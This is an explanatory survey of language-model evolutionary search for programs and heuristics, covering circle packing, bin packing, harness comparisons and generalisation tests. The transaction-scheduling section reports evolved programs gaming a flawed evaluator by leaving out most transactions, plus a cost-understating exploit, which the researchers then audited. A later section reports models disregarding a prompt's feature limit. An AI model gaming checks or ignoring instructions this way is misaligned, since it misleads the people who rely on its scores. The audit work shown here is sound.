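A and B enter the archive. In the second round, the search program picks B as the parent and adds A to the prompt as inspiration. The model keeps B's grid but adds code that shifts the circles slightly at random and then uses a numerical optimiser to adjust all 78 numbers together. The new program, D, runs without errors, passes the overlap check and scores 2.61 (an invented figure), so it becomes the most likely parent for the third round. The best known packings score about 2.636.

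Small changes can't improve B, because its circles are packed so tightly that moving or enlarging one makes it overlap another. The search progressed only because the model changed the method as well as the numbers. A strong model might write a program like D in one attempt, without seeing B.

### Islands, diversity archives and staged evaluation

A search that always edits its best program can get stuck on an arrangement like B. Keeping several archives of programs, called islands, reduces this risk. The search program evolves each island independently and occasionally copies or combines good programs between them. If one island settles on grids, another may still be improving staggered rows.

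A diversity archive keeps programs that differ from the best one. In MAP-Elites, the most common design, the developer chooses a few measurable features, such as a program's length and complexity, and divides their possible values into cells. Each cell holds the best program whose features fall within it. A 30-line program that scores 2.36 can stay in the archive alongside a 200-line program that scores 2.61 because they are in different cells. The drawback is that the model uses part of the budget to edit weaker programs.

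Staged evaluation saves time when the full test is slow. The search first runs each new program on a quick test, then runs the full test only on those that pass. If the quick test takes ten seconds, the full test takes ten minutes and 90% of programs fail the quick test, then evaluating 100 programs takes just under two hours instead of nearly 17. But the search will discard any good program that fails the quick test.

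### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

FunSearch (2023), also from Google DeepMind, already had most of these parts. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) lists its islands, its preference for high-scoring parents, and its prompts with several earlier programs for the model to combine. Its model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 for writing code. FunSearch found rules for packing items into bins, and it found large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three on a line. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 4 of 140 runs found the cap set that made FunSearch well known. At that rate, a researcher would need about 80 runs for a 90% chance of finding it again.

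AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini Flash, which is fast and cheap, to write many candidates, and the stronger Gemini Pro to make the edits where quality matters most. It can evolve code in any programming language, and Google uses some of the results in its own systems. AlphaEvolve is closed-source, so outside researchers mostly study OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation.

Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes three additions designed to reduce the number of samples needed. A rule for choosing parent programs balances high-scoring programs against less explored ones. A novelty check discards new code that is too similar to earlier code. A bandit algorithm learns during the run which of several language models writes the most useful edits and calls that model more often.

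### Recombining pieces of reasoning

Xu and colleagues apply evolutionary search to reasoning as well as programs. Their method, bidirectional evolutionary search, merges and splices solutions with the four operations described in the first section. It is bidirectional because a second process works backwards from the goal. In that process, the model splits the problem into sub-goals, each with its own check, and every few steps it further splits a sub-goal that no candidate has fully met.

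A candidate's score for a goal g is α times its result on g's own check, plus (1 − α) times its average score on g's sub-goals. Suppose the problem is (4 + 6) × 3 / 2 − 5, with one sub-goal for the fraction and one for the subtraction. Candidate A gets the fraction right but subtracts wrongly, and candidate B does the reverse. Each fails the overall check but meets one of the two sub-goals, so with α = 0.5 each scores 0.25. When choosing two parents to merge, the search program scores each pair using the better of the two candidates' results on each check. A and B together score 0.5, while two candidates with the same mistake score 0.25, so the search favours pairs that complement each other.

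Xu and colleagues added their method to ShinkaEvolve and ran both versions three times on circle packing with GPT-5 and equal budgets. With the method, the average score rose from 2.478 to 2.623, and the best from 2.565 to 2.632. OpenEvolve's best score was 2.541, which matches program B in the example to three decimals and suggests that real searches can stall at program B's arrangement.

The gains were smaller on reasoning problems. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method solved 49.4% of AIME problems, compared with 46.7% for majority voting. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it only tied with tree search, at 30.0%. It did better on competitive programming, where the largest model solved 37.1% of problems, compared with 34.0% for tree search. For these problems, the model writes its own checks because it doesn't have the right answers, so if it misunderstands a problem, the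 checks may contain the same mistake as the solutions.

### Nine mathematical bounds at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models and used the same short prompt with little mathematical advice.

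Independent sampling was ordinary best-of-n. In sequential conditioned sampling, the model first wrote a batch of 20 programs. The prompt for each program in the next batch then included three random programs from the previous batch that had run successfully, along with their scores. The process restarted after ten batches. Neither method selected parents for high scores.

| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
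|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
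| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve did better than independent sampling on five and worse on two, and it did better than sequential conditioned sampling on three and worse on four. The simple methods are therefore competitive with ShinkaEvolve, but these results don't show that independent sampling is better.

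Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because all three methods together cost more than $70 per problem. Luck may therefore have decided some of the comparisons. In a separate test with the same minimal advice, ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle-packing score in only one of three runs. With its usual prompt, which contains expert hints about circle packing, it reached that score in all three. The simple methods scored lower with the hints (2.626 and 2.621) than without them. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make.

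AlphaEvolve's results aren't directly comparable, because it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. On the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch one central sphere), it reached 593, far more than any $20 method. Models usually try to construct an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one, such as the existing arrangement of 592 spheres.

Restating the uncertainty inequality problem improved its bound more than searching did. The inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. If each is negative only within some distance of zero, the product of the two distances can't fall below a certain constant. Any such function gives an upper bound on this constant. AlphaEvolve's version builds the function from four components, and searching over their sizes lowered the known bound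 from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight components and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

Restricting a problem had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514. The problem statement therefore limited the result more than the choice of method did, and people wrote the problem statements in all these experiments. Gideoni and colleagues also searched for agent scaffolds, where noisy scores caused further difficulties.

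### Keeping only the best program

Beck and colleagues simplified evolutionary search to store only one program. In each round of their method, hill sampling, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as high. Hill sampling has no islands or diversity archive, and amounts to repeated best-of-n with a new prompt after each improvement.

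On circle packing, an open 20-billion-parameter model reached 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits, in under five hours on eight GPUs. Beck and colleagues call this the best published result, though it exceeds the previous best by less than a hundred-millionth. They note that at this precision even the order of arithmetic operations can determine whether a packing is valid. A more useful finding is that a modest model with a simple loop reached this level. With the same number of outputs, the loop clearly outperformed repeated edits of the starting program.

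On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, hill sampling with a 24-billion-parameter model reached 0.380898, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. The researchers then added other mechanisms, including islands, older programs chosen for diversity, and the output from running the code, but none gave a significant improvement and most made the results worse. They ran each method only about three times, so they could have missed small benefits.

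Hill sampling, plain repeated edits and the other methods all stopped at 1.1095 on the problem of sums and differences of sets, compared with AlphaEvolve's 1.1584. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the starting program, which searches among integers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and contain much larger numbers. In a later run, they used a different model, removed the starting program, allowed more time and added a hint about sparse sets. The score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. A poor starting program can hold back every method that edits it. Gideoni and colleagues scored 1.1237 on this problem with independent sampling, though they used a stronger model.

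Beck and colleagues also used evolution strategies to adjust the model's weights during the search. This method makes small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that raise the average score. On circle packing, it raised the average score but lowered the best score. A search for discoveries needs only one excellent program, so training that makes outputs less risky and more alike can be counterproductive.

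### No search harness is best everywhere

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested the components of evolutionary search on a larger scale. They use "harness" to mean the rules for choosing which earlier programs the model edits and for dividing the budget. Their baseline always edits the best program so far, as hill sampling does. They added components one at a time until they had rebuilt OpenEvolve and the search part of TTT-Discover, a system that treats programs as branches of a tree. They compared 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs.

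The researchers ran each harness five times per combination and compared the best run with the best of five runs drawn at random from a pool of 30 or 100 baseline runs. The most successful harness edited the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier program the other 20%. It beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 combinations in 91% of these comparisons, while the full OpenEvolve design did so in 3%.

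The 91% is weak evidence of an improvement over the baseline because so many harnesses were tested. On its own, the result has a p-value of 0.023, meaning that a harness no better than the baseline would do this well about 2% of the time. But with 30 harnesses, at least one such result is likely by chance, and the p-value corrected for the number of harnesses is 0.68. No harness was reliably better than the baseline across all the combinations, although some did well on particular combinations.

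Gupta and colleagues suggest starting several harnesses and stopping the weak ones early. Halfway through a run, the score correlated strongly with the final score for nearly every combination. Their best schedule starts 12 runs and keeps five after a quarter of a full run's budget, two after half and one after three quarters. In total, it uses the same budget as five full runs. It averaged 85.8%, compared with 84.4% for five baseline runs. On the Heilbronn triangle problem, it raised the smallest model's score from 24.5% to 35.1%, but lowered a slightly larger model's from 56.1% to 52.4%.

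### One run or forty

Developers of new systems usually report that their systems beat older ones. For example, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports better results than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with equal budgets. Many such comparisons use only one to three runs per method.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran each of three methods 40 independent times on each of five tasks, using GPT-5 mini and 200 iterations per run. The methods were OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing parents; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. The tasks were circle packing, Heilbronn triangles and three computer systems problems: serving language models (PRISM), sending data between cloud regions (Cloudcast), and scheduling transactions. From the logs, they calculated the expected best score for every smaller number of runs and iterations.

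The ranking often depended on the number of runs. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last with one run and first with 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second to last. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with 40. Differences in the methods' consistency could explain such reversals. Suppose one method's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, and another's with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 10. The first method scores 5 points higher on average in a single run, but the best of 40 runs averages 104 for the first method and 117 for the second.

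The best way to divide a fixed budget between more runs and longer runs also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 iterations. AdaEvolve's transaction schedulers stopped improving after 40 iterations. The score for 40 runs is uncertain because it is the score of the best program each method found in the whole experiment, and another 40 runs might rank the methods differently.

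### The scheduler that placed 3 of 300 transactions

Transaction scheduling seemed to produce the clearest winner. Each program receives three workloads of 100 transactions and must order them to finish as early as possible. The score is 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time until the last transaction finishes. Each evaluation uses random workloads, so Oved and colleagues re-evaluated each run's best program to limit the optimiser's curse.

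| Method | Best score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | About 200 | About 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each workload and ignored the other 99. The evaluator should have rejected this, but it checked only for repeated or invalid entries, not for missing transactions. Leaving transactions out made the schedule finish sooner. OpenEvolve's best program used the same flaw less conspicuously, by dropping about 45 transactions from one workload.

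Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced the extreme version, so a researcher who made one or three runs would probably have missed it. Oved and colleagues used the benchmark's official evaluator to stay comparable with earlier work, so they kept the program in their main results and explained the flaw in an appendix.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, accounted for the exploit when comparing the same three methods with independent sampling. For each task, the model wrote 8,000 independent samples from the task description alone. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program at first scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample. The researchers then reran the programs and credited each run only with its best program that scheduled all 300 transactions. They excluded three runs in which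 programs using the exploit had filled the top of the archive. AdaEvolve's ratio to independent sampling fell to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because its best programs had scheduled every transaction.

Evolutionary search makes a flaw like this worse. In best-of-n, a sample that exploits the evaluator may win, but it doesn't affect the other samples, and a developer who notices the exploit can take the next-best sample. In evolutionary search, the sample becomes a parent of later candidates. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score.

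The audit also found problems in the other two systems tasks. Cloudcast's evaluator calculated the cost of a transfer from network data that the program supplied, so a program could understate the cost. Correcting this reduced EvoX's lead on Cloudcast from 8% to 5%. On PRISM, the best program in 22 of 120 runs answered only about 2% of requests, but the logs recorded this and the researchers had already excluded such programs. They found no exploits in circle packing or Heilbronn, where the evaluator checks the finished construction directly.

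### Equal numbers of tokens

Most studies give evolution and independent sampling the same number of candidates. This favours evolution, which uses more tokens per candidate because its prompts include the parent program and often several others. In the companion study, each evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task, counting retries and extra calls to the model. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, an evolved candidate used nearly six times as many tokens as an independent sample. On the same task, one evolutionary method used up to 1.9 times as many tokens per candidate as another.

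After the audit, Oved and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens. Evolution led by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method, and independent sampling was slightly ahead on one (OpenEvolve on Cloudcast). On the other three pairs, all on Heilbronn, evolution led by 23 to 28%.

Counting tokens instead of candidates changed the results less than the study's title suggests, and far less than correcting the evaluator on a single task did. After the audit, evolution's average lead was 9% with equal numbers of candidates and 7% with equal tokens. Extra samples take little compute, but they had stopped adding much. The last doubling of independent samples improved the best score by 3.6% on Cloudcast, 1.4% on Heilbronn and less than 0.5% on the other three tasks.

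### When evolution is worth its cost

These margins would probably be larger in longer searches. Oved and colleagues had to stop each comparison when they ran out of independent samples, at 28 to 48 million tokens. By then they had used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, and evolution's scores were still rising while those of independent sampling had nearly levelled off. They therefore describe the margins as lower bounds.

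Evolution helps most when a task offers a long series of improvements that each raise the score, as in the example with five improvements. Heilbronn appears to be such a task. The goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, and each adjustment that enlarges this smallest triangle raises the score. On the other four tasks, GPT-5 mini could write a nearly equivalent program from scratch.

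A small percentage gain can also be a large advance. On circle packing, EvoX and AdaEvolve scored 4% higher than independent sampling. Their best packings scored about 2.636, which implies that independent sampling reached only about 2.54, close to program B in the example. The 4% is therefore most of the difference between a simple grid with one extra circle and the best packings known. That difference is what matters in a search for mathematical records, whereas a 4% gain in scheduling may not justify the extra cost.

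Evolution's advantage over sampling also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led at equal tokens by 1 to 7% on circle packing and 17 to 26% on Heilbronn, similar to the earlier results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Oved and colleagues tested only on the three systems tasks, it led by 30% on average. Its lead on Cloudcast was 53 to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas it had been roughly level with sampling there with GPT-5 mini.

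## Tests of selected programs on new problem instances

To measure how well a selected program generalises, researchers run it unchanged on held-out instances, which may be larger, follow a different distribution, or both. Most of these tests are of heuristics, quick rules that find good but not always optimal solutions, and the most common test problem is online bin packing.

### How online bin packing works

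The task is to pack items of various sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. Items arrive one at a time, and the program must place each item before the next arrives. An evolved heuristic takes the item's size and the free space in every bin, and returns a score for each bin. A fixed solver then puts the item in the highest-scoring bin. After the last item, the evaluator calculates the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound, such as the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin.

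Researchers usually compare evolved bin-packing heuristics with two older rules. First fit puts each item in the earliest-opened bin with enough room, and best fit puts it in the fullest bin that has room.

Suppose each bin holds 10 units. Items of sizes 7 and 4 have arrived, so two bins are open, with 3 and 6 units free. The next item has size 2. Best fit puts it in the fuller bin, which leaves 1 and 6 units free. A "tight-fit" rule uses the fuller bin only if the item fills it exactly, and otherwise uses the emptier one, which here leaves 3 and 4 units free.

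| Items that arrive next | Best fit | Tight-fit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3, then 4 | 3 bins | 2 bins |
| 6 | 2 bins | 3 bins |

The tight-fit rule works better when small items are common, and best fit works better when large items are. An evolutionary search can find a rule that suits the item sizes common in its training instances, but the advantage may disappear when the sizes change.

### FunSearch's original tests

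FunSearch started from best fit, and several of the heuristics it found work much like the tight-fit rule. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, which introduced FunSearch, reports tests on two groups of instances. FunSearch evolved one heuristic on instances with as many items as those in OR1, the smallest of four standard datasets, and this heuristic was then tested on all four. It evolved another on instances whose item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a skewed distribution similar to those in many real scheduling problems. The table gives the percentage of excess bins.

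| Test instances | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR2 | 6.45 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| OR3 | 5.74 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| OR4 | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

The evolved heuristics did better on larger instances, which is good evidence of transfer to new sizes. For the Weibull instances, multiplying each percentage by the number of items gives nearly the same result (34, 32 and 30), so the heuristic wasted about the same number of bins whether it packed 5,000 items or 100,000. This may explain the improvement, since a fixed waste matters less as the number of bins grows. Best fit's waste, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the number of items.

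However, the test instances had the same distribution of item sizes as the training instances, so the results show little about what happens when the distribution changes.

### Later benchmarks

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five evolved and five hand-designed heuristics on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. They left out the datasets that most resembled FunSearch's training instances. Best fit used the fewest excess bins in total and came first on all but two datasets. FunSearch's heuristic for the OR datasets came second overall and was close to best fit on most of them. FunSearch's Weibull heuristic, which had been 0.03% above the lower bound in the original tests, came last on every dataset, including one with a million Weibull-distributed items per instance.

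Two heuristics developed on the same training instances can also generalise very differently. A second FunSearch heuristic for the OR datasets ranked first outright on one dataset but eighth overall. A developer who looked only at training scores could easily have chosen the one that generalised worse.

Fixed numbers in the code are one likely cause of poor transfer. The heuristic that came second gives a bin 3 points if at most three units would remain free, 2 points if at most five would, and 1 point if at most seven would. These thresholds suit a bin of 100 units, but some of the benchmark's bins hold over a million, and almost all of those get the same score. If the solver breaks ties by choosing the earliest bin, the heuristic behaves like first fit in these cases, which may be why it did not do worse.

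Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EoH-S*, ran the published Weibull heuristic at other instance sizes and bin capacities. With 10,000 items and a capacity of 200, it used 1.20% excess bins, compared with 1.54% for best fit. With 1,000 items and a capacity of 500, it used 61.7%, compared with 1.2% for best fit. They also ran FunSearch again on 128 training instances of varied length. The new heuristic used only 1.24% excess bins in the second setting, but it used 1.52% in the first, where it barely beat best fit.

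*LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with a similar result, using 94,500 bin-packing instances that differed in length, capacity, item sizes and order of arrival. The best single heuristic from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a system that evolves written ideas along with code, used 10.93% excess bins, compared with 10.94% for best fit. In bin packing, a single evolved heuristic seems to gain its advantage by specialising, and a search over varied instances tends to produce something like best fit.

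### Evolving heuristics against hard instances

Several groups have proposed remedies, and each chose the test instances and the rival methods' settings for its own comparison. Sim and colleagues, by contrast, proposed no remedy.

Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, add hard instances to the training set during the search. For bin packing, their method works as follows:

1. The search starts with five Weibull instances of 5,000 items each. GPT-5-mini writes and edits heuristics, as in other evolutionary systems.
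2. Every five generations, a separate search takes the best heuristic and looks for instances on which it does badly. This search uses no language model. It describes each instance by 18 numbers, most of which set the mixture and shapes of nine basic distributions, such as mostly small items, mostly large items or two separate peaks.
3. If an instance lies too far from the nearest training instance, the program moves it back to a maximum distance, ε.
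4. The program keeps the half of the instances that cause the most waste, combines and alters them, and repeats the process for four rounds.
5. It adds the hardest instance to the training set and scores every heuristic again.

The distance is the average absolute difference between two distributions. Suppose 50% of the items in a training instance are small, 30% medium and 20% large, while the proposed shares are 20%, 20% and 60%. The differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.267. If ε is 0.1, the program moves the shares 37.5% of the way from the training values to the proposed ones, giving 38.75% small, 26.25% medium and 35% large. The new instance has a higher share of large items than the original but still resembles it.

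Liu, Figalli and colleagues score each heuristic by its average result over the growing training set. In principle, the method should use the worst result, but single odd instances dominated the search when it did. Because it uses the average, the method doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case.

They report that existing methods "degrade by up to 19×" under distribution shift, but this figure compares two methods on the same shifted instances. With 5,000 items, a bin capacity of 200 and exponentially distributed item sizes, EoH used 5.303% excess bins and RAISE 0.273%, a ratio of 19.4. Best fit used 0.300%, so the ratio is large mainly because EoH did badly.

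| Method | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 1.717 | 2.803 | 1.914 | 0.300 | 3.006 | 1.948 |
| EoH | 5.182 | 6.308 | 1.321 | 5.303 | 5.765 | 4.776 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 3.814 | 4.225 | 0.822 | 3.435 | 1.997 | 2.859 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.954 | 2.914 | 1.253 | 0.314 | 1.919 | 1.671 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.785 | 3.402 | 1.011 | 0.273 | 2.636 | 2.021 |
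| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.670 | 2.763 | 2.062 | 0.354 | 2.803 | 1.930 |

Two of the four settings did worse than best fit on average, one did barely better, and only ε = 0.002 was clearly ahead. The averages go up and down as ε increases, so chance may explain part of that lead, and a developer facing an unknown distribution would not know which setting to choose. Over all 60 bin-packing test sets, RAISE with ε = 0.002 averaged 1.95%, compared with 2.10% for best fit.

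The search for hard instances seems to help, since the average rose from 1.95% to 3.60% without it. The value of the distance limit is less certain. Leaving out the step that moves distant instances back raised the average to 5.96%, which is worse than using no hard instances. However, another version without the limit averaged 2.01%.

There was no such collapse in scheduling or routing. In online job-shop scheduling, where jobs arrive over time and each needs several machines, EoH's schedules were at most 1.2% longer than RAISE's and 9 to 10% shorter than those from the best hand-designed rule. In vehicle routing, the two methods differed by 1% or less, and EoH was slightly ahead with 15 vehicles. The large failures under distribution shift were all in bin packing, where a simple old rule is already hard to beat.

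### Explaining failures to the model

In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) also use hard instances, but they tell the language model why a heuristic fails on them. Their system, Robusta, starts with a traffic-engineering heuristic that Microsoft uses to route data through a network. The heuristic sends small demands along their shortest paths and then finds the best routes for the rest.

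An analysis program searches for inputs on which this heuristic falls furthest short of the optimum, and groups them into regions with a common cause. In one region, many small flows share a bottleneck with a few large ones. The heuristic places the small flows first and leaves too little capacity for the large ones. A language model turns such explanations into suggestions, and the search then evolves a separate heuristic for each region. The heuristic it found for this region places the largest flows first.

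Karimi and colleagues report worst-case performance about 28 times better than FunSearch's on this one problem. "Worst case" here means the worst result on a set of difficult inputs, not a proven limit. During the search, those inputs came from analysing the original heuristic, because the analysis program needs a mathematical model of each heuristic and the language model could not supply one. A new heuristic may have different weaknesses that these inputs don't reveal.

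On a network with 196 nodes, the original heuristic fell up to 46% short of the optimum, and a heuristic that Robusta had evolved on a smaller network fell up to 27% short. That is a useful improvement without further search, though much smaller than a factor of 28. The two improvements are measured against different baselines, so they don't show how much of Robusta's lead over FunSearch remained on the larger network.

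### Evolving a set of heuristics

A developer can keep several heuristics if no single one suits every instance. EoH-S evolves a set of ten and scores the set by its best result on each instance. For a set H and m instances, the score is (1/m) Σᵢ min f(h, i), where f(h, i) is the waste of heuristic h on instance i and the minimum is over the heuristics in H.

Under this rule, a heuristic with a poor average can be a valuable member of the set. Suppose three heuristics waste the following percentages of bins:

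| Heuristic | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| B | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.10 |
| C | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.33 |

A and B together score 2.97, while A and C score 2.33. An ordinary search would discard C. EoH-S first keeps the heuristic with the best average, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the set's score. It also chooses as parents the two heuristics whose results differ most across the instances.

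With 10,000 items and a capacity of 200, the EoH-S set used 0.14% excess bins, compared with 1.08% for the ten best heuristics from ReEvo, a system that also prompts the model to reflect on earlier results. Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested EoH-S on the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They evolved the heuristics on instances with at most 200 clustered cities and tested them on instances with evenly spread cities. With 500 cities, routes from EoH-S were 11.1% longer than those from a strong specialised solver, compared with 15.7% for the next-best set.

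For the travelling salesman problem, this is best-of-ten with an exact scorer, because the program can build ten routes, measure them and keep the shortest. It can't do this in online bin packing, where each item is already in its bin by the time the heuristics can be compared. A user would therefore get the 0.14% only by always guessing the right heuristic in advance. The RAISE experiments used only the top heuristic from EoH-S. That heuristic averaged 1.828% on the five shifted distributions, only slightly better than best fit.

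Zhang and colleagues divide bin-packing instances into 4,500 types, evolve a heuristic for each of 3,150 types, and choose one of these heuristics for each new instance. On the types left out of the search, excess bins were 4.78% when a language model chose the heuristic, compared with 10.84% for EoH. Choosing at random among the heuristics for the most similar types did almost as well, at 4.95%. The method requires the number of items, their average size and their order of arrival in advance, which a real online packer may not know. Building the collection of heuristics also takes about 2.5 million model queries.

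### Programs that ignored a simplicity instruction

In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026), the programs that generalised best used more than three features, although the prompt included the instruction "Use up to 3 features". Developers sometimes ask the model for short programs because simple rules often transfer better than complicated ones.

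Each program gives a short factual claim an uncertainty score, which estimates how likely the claim is to be false. It computes the score from values inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such as the probability of each token in the claim. The search rated the programs on the training part of the PopQA dataset by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random false claim gets a higher score than a random true one. Seleznyov and colleagues then tested the chosen programs on new PopQA claims and on eight other datasets. The best programs significantly beat the strongest hand-designed method on six of the nine datasets and tied with it on one.

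An open model, gpt-oss-120B, followed the instruction, while Claude models wrote programs with 10 to 30 features or more. The Claude programs generalised better, although in statistical theory extra features raise the risk of overfitting. Seleznyov and colleagues suggest that the language model's prior knowledge and the step-by-step selection of whole programs together limit overfitting.

One of the researchers' experiments partly tests this idea. The best Claude program adds up 36 features, each multiplied by a weight. The researchers kept the features but replaced the weights with ones fitted to the same PopQA training data by logistic regression, an ordinary statistical method. They did the same for a middle-ranked program. If evolution had found unusually robust weights, the regression weights should have done worse on the eight unseen datasets. On average, they scored about 0.01 lower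 for the best program and 0.01 higher for the other, so there was no overall difference.

The weights therefore don't explain the good generalisation, but the choice of features might, which would fit the part of the explanation about prior knowledge. The good generalisation may also be less surprising than the theory suggests. In another experiment, the researchers drew about 1,850 claims from the PopQA training data, at least 50 for each of the 36 features, and a weighted sum of 36 features need not overfit badly with that much data.

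The experiment also doesn't show that disobeying the instruction helped, because Claude and gpt-oss-120B differ in many ways and no Claude run kept to three features. Among the Claude models, longer programs reliably scored better only with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, not with the newer Opus 4.6. A direct test would run the same model with and without a limit that the evaluator enforces.

Seleznyov and colleagues used the same programs for a different task, deciding which of the Llama model's own answers to withhold in work such as translation and summarisation. The best programs only matched simple existing methods, and many did worse.

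### A held-out test inside each puzzle

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) gives a few example pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the input into the output. The solver must produce the output for a new input. A language model can write many candidate programs, and the developer keeps those that reproduce all the example outputs and runs them on the new input to test whether they generalise.

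A program can pass every demonstration and still implement the wrong rule. Suppose each demonstration flips a grid from left to right, and the top half of every grid mirrors the bottom half. A program that rotates the grid by 180 degrees also passes. If a new grid lacks this symmetry, the two programs give different answers, and the demonstrations provide no reason to prefer either.

Sampling more programs produces more that have the right rule and more that pass by accident, so letting the passing programs vote on the output for a new instance helps, as it does with incomplete test suites. If 8 of 8,000 programs have the right rule and another 16 pass by accident, the right output wins as long as no wrong output gets 8 or more votes.

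In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per ARC-AGI puzzle, selected among them by their results on the demonstrations, and solved about half of a public test set. Newer models score far higher on these puzzles, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

### Constructions that work for every size

Mathematicians sometimes want a program that gives a valid construction for every problem size, not only those tested. FunSearch's work on cap sets (sets of grid points with no three on a line) shows how researchers can arrive at one. The researchers wanted a better lower bound on how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. They used admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones.

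FunSearch first found a program for admissible sets in 12 dimensions, which raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Researchers reading the code noticed that it treated the coordinates as four groups of three and that the resulting set had a matching symmetry. They restricted the search to symmetric sets, which made much larger cases manageable. A set in 24 dimensions raised the lower bound to 2.2202, while the best known upper bound is 2.756. Because the original program was readable, people could extract an idea that worked at larger sizes, though the program didn't produce the later results by itself.

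In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search directly for general constructions. The evolved program takes the size as an input and must work for all sizes, so it cannot simply store one good answer. This is harder, but it rules out solutions that depend on peculiarities of a single size.

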